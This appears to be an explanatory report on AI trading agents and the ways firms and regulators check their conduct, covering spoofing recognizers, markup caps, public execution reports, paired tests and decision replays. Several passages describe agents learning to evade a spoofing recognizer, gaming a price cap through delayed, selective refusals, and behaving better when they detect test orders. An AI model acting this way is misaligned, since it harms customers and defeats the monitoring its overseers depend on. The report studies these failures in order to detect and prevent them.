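As written, the second method can backfire when an action's value is negative. A score of 0.9 changes a value of −2 to −0.2, which makes the suspicious action more likely. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

The table gives average daily results. The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Recognizer's average score | Agent's profit | Result for each other fast trader |
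|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed, honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learns, but cannot post bids and wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learns without limits | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learns with changed rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learns with changed choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Guidance reduced the recognizer's score by at least 90%, and the guided agent still made about 40 times as much as the honest agent. Guidance also eliminated the unlimited agent's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when someone accepted its fake bids.

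Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The last column makes this doubtful, because the guided agents still cost each of the other fast traders about $84,000 to $86,000 a day, roughly 50 times as much as the honest agent did. Some of the extra profit may have come from legitimate use of waiting orders, which the honest agent did not have. But the same groups gained and lost as under open spoofing, so the agents may have found a milder form that the recognizer did not detect. An average score of 0.043 could also mean that the agent spoofed openly in about 4% of its sequences. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only what the recognizer detects.

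Spoofing in this experiment hurt the fast traders, not the 1,000 slower traders who most resemble retail customers. Gains and losses in the simulated market almost cancel out, and the agent that spoofed without limits kept less than 1% of what the fast traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the slower traders, presumably because they were on the other side of the trades when fake bids misled the fast ones. Retail traders in real markets could still lose from spoofing, especially if they buy because a price is rising. Even so, a firm can't assume that an agent trained not to spoof treats its retail customers well.

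### How agents and firms get around the limits

**Delay and refusal.** An agent whose markup is capped may look for profit in something the cap does not cover. By trial and error, it could discover one-sided last look, which means delaying trades and rejecting only those that a price move has turned against it. Suppose it quotes a share at the maximum markup of 5 cents, then waits while the share's value rises or falls by 10 cents, with equal odds. If it confirms sales only after a fall, it earns 15 cents half the time, averaging 7.5 cents per request instead of 5. Every quote meets the cap, but the customers whose trades go through pay 15 cents more than the share is worth at confirmation.

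To prevent this, the firm should measure the markup at the moment of the trade, set a maximum response time, and stop the agent from refusing requests based on which way the price moved. Training should also score refused requests, because an agent scored only on completed trades can improve its record by turning away anyone it can't overcharge.

Some refusals are reasonable. If a rarely traded bond costs 8 cents per unit to handle and the cap is 5 cents, the dealer loses money on every sale. An investor who must raise cash within the hour would get no bid, which could be worse than a bad one. A cap that rises with the cost and risk of the trade would help, although it would also give the firm a reason to exaggerate both.

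**Errors in the recognizer.** Byrd's recognizer made hardly any mistakes on the handwritten spoofer, but that was an easy test because the spoofer was not designed to evade it. A learning agent tries many variations and repeats whatever is profitable, so it can find mistakes that a random test misses. For example, it might stretch a spoofing pattern over more than 20 actions. Byrd cites research by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofer learned to make its orders look like market making while a detector learned to tell the two apart.

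Byrd recommends using several recognizers. This helps only if they make different mistakes, which is less likely when they all learn from the same handwritten spoofer. A firm could also retrain them on what its agent does after guidance, and keep one recognizer out of the agent's training. If that one gives much higher spoofing scores than the others, the agent has probably learned to avoid detection by the others.

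A firm that accepts these limits may lose business to one that does not. In the markup example, a rival that charges captive customers 20 cents earns 5.625 cents more per request than a firm that keeps to the cap. The rival could offer brokers part of the difference as payment for order flow. If the brokers accept it and mostly ignore prices, the more honest firm loses the orders and its restraint doesn't help the customers. If brokers send orders to whoever has recently given the best prices, the firm that charges 5 cents should win them.

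Spoofing is different, because a firm that stops doing it does not win customers. Byrd's guided agents earned only about a third as much as the unlimited agent, so a firm would have little commercial reason to adopt the guidance unless its rivals had to do the same. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require a set of recognizers as part of a firm's efforts to prevent disruptive trading.

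Other traders can also exploit the one-sided pricing rule. If being a retail customer can only improve a trader's price, professionals have a reason to pose as retail customers, for example by splitting their orders among many small accounts. The dealer would then lose money on orders it believed were safe and would have to charge real retail customers more. To prevent this, the dealer could remove an account's discount when the price repeatedly moves against the dealer after that account's trades. The account would then pay the standard price and no more, so the rule would still protect a retail trader who had merely been lucky.

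## How outsiders can check an agent's conduct

A firm may cap its agent's markups and train it not to exploit confused customers, but a customer who sees only a price can't tell whether the firm followed its own rules. To check, outsiders need either many trades to examine or access to the agent. Some of this evidence is free to download, but some exists only inside the firm.

### Public execution reports

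In the US, Rule 606 requires brokers to disclose how they route stock orders, as the SEC's *Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) notes. Their published reports name the main venues they use and the payments they receive from those venues.

Rule 605 covers the results. Since August 1, 2026, an amended version has applied to brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts as well as to exchanges and wholesalers, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026). Each firm must publish a detailed monthly report, broken down by stock, order type and order size, and a shorter summary. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Disclosure of order execution information*, lists dozens of statistics, including:

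- how many shares received price improvement, and how much
- the effective spread as a percentage of the quoted spread
- how long orders took, starting with those filled in under 100 microseconds
- the realized spread at five points from 50 milliseconds to five minutes after the trade

These reports let anyone compare brokers, but they contain only averages. A broker whose customers all pay 3 cents a share over the midpoint would report the same figure as a broker where half the customers pay 1 cent and the other half, who never check prices, pay 5 cents.

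A firm that picks its trades can also go unnoticed in an average. In the earlier example of a wholesaler that knew a share's value, the buyers whose orders it filled lost $1.49 a share, and those it passed on to the exchange gained 50 cents. The average loss across all the buyers was about 50 cents a share, almost exactly what they would have lost if the wholesaler had filled every order at a cent below the ask. Under Rule 605, a wholesaler counts the shares it fills itself separately from those it sends elsewhere, but it reports one average realized spread for both, so the public can't make the comparison that would expose this wholesaler.

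The reports cover only stocks, although the evidence against payment for order flow is stronger for options. They also leave out certain orders that arrive during trading halts or when one exchange's bid is above another's ask. Those orders could distort the averages, but customers are also especially likely to get stale prices at those moments. The SEC warns in the rule that the statistics alone do not reliably show whether a broker failed to get a customer the best terms reasonably available.

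### Why price improvement is not enough

Price improvement is only as good a measure as the displayed quote it is compared with. *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO* (Basar, 2026) reports that critics fear this quote would get worse if the SEC dropped the order protection rule.

Price improvement also ignores much of the cost of waiting. Suppose a broker's agent splits a customer's order for 300 shares into three parts and sends them a few minutes apart while the price is rising:

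| Part of the order | Midpoint | Ask | Price paid | Price improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 shares | $20.02 | $20.04 | $20.03 | 1 cent |
| Second 100 shares | $20.05 | $20.07 | $20.06 | 1 cent |
| Third 100 shares | $20.08 | $20.10 | $20.09 | 1 cent |

The customer's record shows $3 of price improvement. But the average price was $20.06, 4 cents per share above the midpoint when the order arrived, or $12 in total. This is the implementation shortfall, which the FCA's *Best execution in UK listed cash equities* (2025) defines as the difference between the price when the broker receives the order and the final execution price. Buying all 300 shares at once for $20.03 each would have cost a total of $3 over the midpoint.

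A high shortfall on one order proves little, because the price could just as easily have fallen while the agent waited. If the shortfall stays high over thousands of orders, though, the agent is probably waiting too long or revealing what it is about to do.

Shortfall doesn't show whether a firm traded quickly because it expected the price to move. Suppose an agent sells a customer 100 shares at $20.03, when the midpoint is $20.02, because it has detected that the price is about to drop. The customer gets a cent of price improvement, and the shortfall is only a cent. A minute later the midpoint is $19.95, and the customer's markout, which compares the trade price with the later market price, is −8 cents a share.

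| Measure | What it compares the trade price with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price improvement | The displayed quote | A wide or stale quote, and the cost of splitting an order |
| Implementation shortfall | The price when the broker received the order | A firm that trades because it expects the price to move |
| Markout | The price a set time after the trade | The cost of delay before the trade |

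### Matched test orders

An outsider can avoid many of the problems with averages by placing test orders. In a matched test, researchers send the same order through several brokers at the same moment, so the stock, size and time can't explain a difference in price. The 85,000-order experiment used this method and found large price differences between brokers.

A matched test can show that one broker's customers pay more than another's, but not whether that is because they are better informed or because their broker is inattentive. The test also covers only the kinds of orders the researchers send, so a good result on $100 orders doesn't rule out an agent treating $10,000 orders badly.

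### Paired tests

A paired test compares how a firm treats two customers. Researchers have long used this method to look for discrimination by landlords and employers, sending applicants who differ only in, say, race. To test a dealer's chat agent, two people could ask for a price on the same bond at the same time. One would mention having checked other dealers' prices, and the other would say, "I'm new to this. Is that a good price?" If the beginner consistently gets a worse price, the agent is reacting to apparent inexperience.

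Everything else has to match, including the size of the trade, the age of the account and the customer's past orders. The testers should randomly assign who plays the beginner and who sends the request first, because one request could affect the dealer's next quote. They also need to record refusals and delays, since an agent with a capped markup could still take advantage of a customer by backing out of trades. Brokers must verify customers' identities, so the testers would have to be real people with real accounts.

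**How many orders it takes.** Prices vary for many reasons, so a small difference between the two groups could be chance. The standard formula for the number of orders needed in each group is

orders per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The first number, 1.960, sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of an honest firm has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The second, 0.842, sets the power at 80%, which means that a real difference of the chosen size has an 80% chance of being detected. Suppose prices, measured from the midpoint, have a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the testers want to detect a difference of half a cent:

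2 × 7.85 × (5 ÷ 0.5)² = 1,570 orders per group

The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Difference to detect | Orders per group |
|---|---|
| 2 cents | about 100 |
| 0.9 cents ($20.039 instead of $20.03) | about 485 |
| 0.5 cents | about 1,570 |
| 0.1 cents | about 39,000 |

The half-cent test needs 3,140 orders in total. If each order is for 100 shares, and buying and then selling them costs $2, the trading costs are about $6,300. A regulator or a university could afford that, but it would be unreasonable to expect an individual who suspects overcharging to pay it.

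Sending the orders in simultaneous pairs can make the test much smaller, because whatever moves the market affects both prices. If the correlation between the two prices in a pair is 0.9, the testers need only about 157 pairs. If the prices are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't help and they still need 1,570.

A regulator that tested 20 honest firms at the 5% significance level would wrongly accuse one of them on average. Lowering the level to 0.25% for each firm would keep the chance of any false accusation at about 5%, but would require almost 3,000 orders per group.

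The formula also covers only the average overcharge. An agent that overcharges one beginner in 20 by 10 cents has the same average as one that overcharges every beginner by half a cent, but each victim loses 20 times as much. Testers should therefore look at the worst prices as well as the average.

A paired test can't detect an agent that overcharges everyone equally. It is also useless on an anonymous exchange, where the agent has no data on whether a beginner or a hedge fund posted the order.

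### Regulators' records and public blockchains

Regulators can study real orders instead of placing test orders. The main US source of order records is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders and trades in stocks and options. With these records, the SEC could separate the orders a wholesaler filled itself from those it passed on and compare their markouts (how the price moved after each trade). It could also check whether a firm bought shares for itself just before filling a customer's order.

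Doherty reported in August that the SEC was considering taking direct control of the database (*SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). On November 20, the SEC proposed changes to how the database is run and paid for, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

Even complete trading records show only what a firm did, not what its agent was responding to. If beginners get worse prices, the cause might be their inexperience or that they trade at busier times. The records also leave out what a chat agent told a customer and any quotes the customer turned down.

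A public blockchain lets anyone do some of this checking, as the studies of Polymarket show. But it identifies accounts, not the people or software behind them, and a firm can spread its trades over many accounts. It also doesn't record canceled quotes, so it is of little help in detecting spoofing.

### How well firms check themselves

Neither regulators nor researchers can examine every order, so they rely heavily on firms to find their own failures. In December 2025 the FCA reported on how eight wholesale banks monitor best execution in UK shares. Together, the banks accounted for about 38% of the value traded in the market it examined.

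The FCA found that practices had improved since the last review in 2014 and that the banks' monitoring could identify good and bad results. It found no evidence that filling orders from the banks' own accounts was harming clients. However, most banks' frameworks rarely led them to conclude that they had failed to deliver best execution. Failures may have been rare, or the tests may have been too easy to pass. The FCA suggests that in such cases senior managers should ask whether the tests are tough enough. One bank had not changed its thresholds for flagging trades since introducing them several years earlier.

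Compliance staff often lacked the means to challenge the traders, which is their job. At most banks, they examined procedures rather than the prices clients got. Some had no access to price feeds and relied on the traders to explain the data. At one bank, compliance staff who had their own data questioned a rise in alerts, and the bank changed how its software routed orders.

This problem is likely to be worse with a trained agent, because even its engineers may be unable to explain its prices. Compliance staff would need the agent's inputs as well as a price feed.

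Some senior managers also relied too heavily on clients staying with the bank as a sign of good execution. That is weak evidence when the clients are professionals and weaker still when they are retail traders. In Anthropic's experiment with bargaining agents, people with a weaker model got worse prices but were just as satisfied as people with a stronger one.

None of the banks specifically monitored whether different types of client got different results, because they didn't expect any difference. The FCA compared clients who brought in more revenue with those who brought in less and found no significant gap, so the banks' expectation was reasonable for their software, which was generally available to all clients. But the same expectation would not be safe for an agent that sets a separate price for each customer.

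Regulators penalize firms that neglect these checks. The broker Tastytrade will pay FINRA $850,000 to settle claims that it did not properly review the quality of customers' stock trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

### Replaying the agent's decisions

An auditor with access to the agent can test what caused a price. The firm logs everything the agent received before each quote, such as market prices, its own holdings and the customer's history. The auditor then reruns the same version of the agent with one input changed and compares the quotes.

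Suppose a dealer's agent quoted a saver €10,150 for a bond. An auditor replays the request without the record that the saver usually accepts the first price, changing nothing else, and the agent quotes €10,060. The record therefore raised her quote by €90. A paired test with real accounts could find the same pattern, but a replay can show it for an individual customer and without market noise.

If the agent runs on a language model, it may give different answers to identical inputs, so one replay is not enough. If the standard deviation between runs is €20, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of €10 is about 63 for each version, by the sample-size formula. These runs take minutes and require no trades.

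Replays have limits too. An agent that has learned to overcharge everybody will quote the same high price whichever customer detail the auditor changes. Removing one detail may also make no difference if others reveal the same information. And a replay shows only the agent's next step, so it can't show whether a lower quote would have led the customer to buy more or other dealers to change their prices.

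The auditor must also know that the logs and the model are genuine. A firm could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and of each version of the agent. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator would see the files themselves only if it opened an investigation, but the firm could not secretly alter them after handing over the fingerprints.

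### Telling customers why they got a prompt

Similar methods can explain why an app encouraged someone to trade. In *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading*, a student note in the *New York University Law Review*, Cielak (2026) proposes that brokers disclose the main factors behind each prompt. Cielak prefers this to the SEC's abandoned plan to make firms eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in such prompts, because customers would keep features they enjoy and could decide for themselves.

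The proposal uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose an app scores how strongly to prompt a customer to buy a share, using two facts:

| What the model is given | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 10 |
| The customer has bought after past price drops | 20 |
| The share fell 5% today | 14 |
| Both facts | 40 |

Adding the customer's history raises the score by 10 points if the model has not been given today's fall, and by 26 if it has. The average, 18, is the Shapley value of the history. The same calculation gives 12 for today's fall, and the two values add up to the 30-point rise from 10 to 40. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so Cielak would let firms estimate the values from a sample of them.

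In Cielak's example, an investor named Margaret gets a message urging her to buy Nvidia shares after their price falls. The app then shows her two lists of up to seven factors each. The first explains why the app chose her, and includes her habit of trading during market drops (+20%). The second explains why the model rated the shares a good investment.

The first list could be valuable, because few customers suspect that an app has studied when they are most likely to trade. But neither sample list includes the broker's revenue. A model trained to increase trading would not need revenue as an input, because it would already have learned in training which prompts make people trade. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs, so they would not reveal the goal of increasing trading. Margaret should also be told what the model was trained to achieve and what the broker earns if she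 follows the suggestion.

An explanation can also become part of the sales pitch. One sample entry describes volatility as "historically linked to growth opportunities", which sounds like a reason to buy. Another gives the reason for the Nvidia prompt as Margaret's portfolio needing a small company's shares, although Nvidia is one of the largest companies. A customer in a hurry could miss that mistake. Cielak acknowledges the risk of giving people too much information.

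The data might be more useful to a regulator than to Margaret. If recent losses were a leading factor in a million prompts, that would be strong evidence that an app targets people who are chasing their losses. A regulator could ask for the same breakdown of a dealer's prices, to see how much of each markup came from the customer's behavior.

### Testing rules in the EU and UK

The EU regulation RTS 6 requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them and after any material change. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for it.

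The tests check whether the software works properly with a venue's systems, whether it can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and how it behaves in different scenarios. Firms must also block orders that exceed limits on price or size, and review their algorithms every year.

These rules are meant to prevent disorderly markets and abusive practices such as manipulation. A good scenario test could therefore catch an agent that pushes up a price to profit from a contract tied to it, if prices in the simulation respond to the agent's orders. But a dealer's agent could pass every required test and still charge inexperienced savers more. The mandatory price limits apply to orders sent to trading venues, so they may not cover a quote sent directly to a customer's phone.

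A firm could add a paired test to the same process by giving its agent thousands of simulated customers who differ only in apparent experience. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a cent would take about 78,000 requests, which are much cheaper to simulate than to make with real orders.

ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent retrains every night and its average markup rises by 0.05 cents each time. With a standard deviation of 5 cents, detecting one night's change would take about 157,000 orders per group, yet after 100 nights the markup would have risen by 5 cents. The firm should compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not just with the previous night's.

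The UK has its own version of RTS 6, and compliance is uneven. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the FCA reviewed ten firms that trade on their own account. It found that most understood their obligations well, but it also found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse.

### Secrecy, updates and suspected tests

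Firms have good reason to keep some of this information secret. If a market maker published its pricing rule, faster traders could predict its quotes and exploit them, and it would have to charge everyone more. A confidential audit would not reveal the rule to those traders. The auditor could replay decisions by feeding inputs to the agent and reading its quotes, without seeing how the model works. The public would have to trust the auditor, so the auditor should at least publish its method and results.

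Evidence about an agent's conduct goes out of date quickly if the agent is updated often. A firm has one month after each calendar month ends to publish its Rule 605 report, so an order from August 1 may not appear in the figures until the end of September. An agent that retrains weekly would have changed about eight times by then. A paired test that lasts six weeks would average the behavior of several versions. Firms can reduce these problems by recording which version produced each quote and keeping the old versions for replay.

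An agent may also behave better when it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Even a simple pricing agent could learn to treat test orders differently if they follow a pattern, such as many accounts buying $100 of the same share at once and selling it half an hour later.

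Testers can make their accounts harder to recognize by varying the size and timing of their orders and using accounts with ordinary histories. Auditors can also replay real decisions, which are harder to recognize as tests if only one plausible detail is changed. A regulator can also compare the prices test accounts get with those in its records for similar real customers. If the test accounts consistently get better prices, the agent may have learned to recognize them, and the regulator should replay the real customers' orders to find out.
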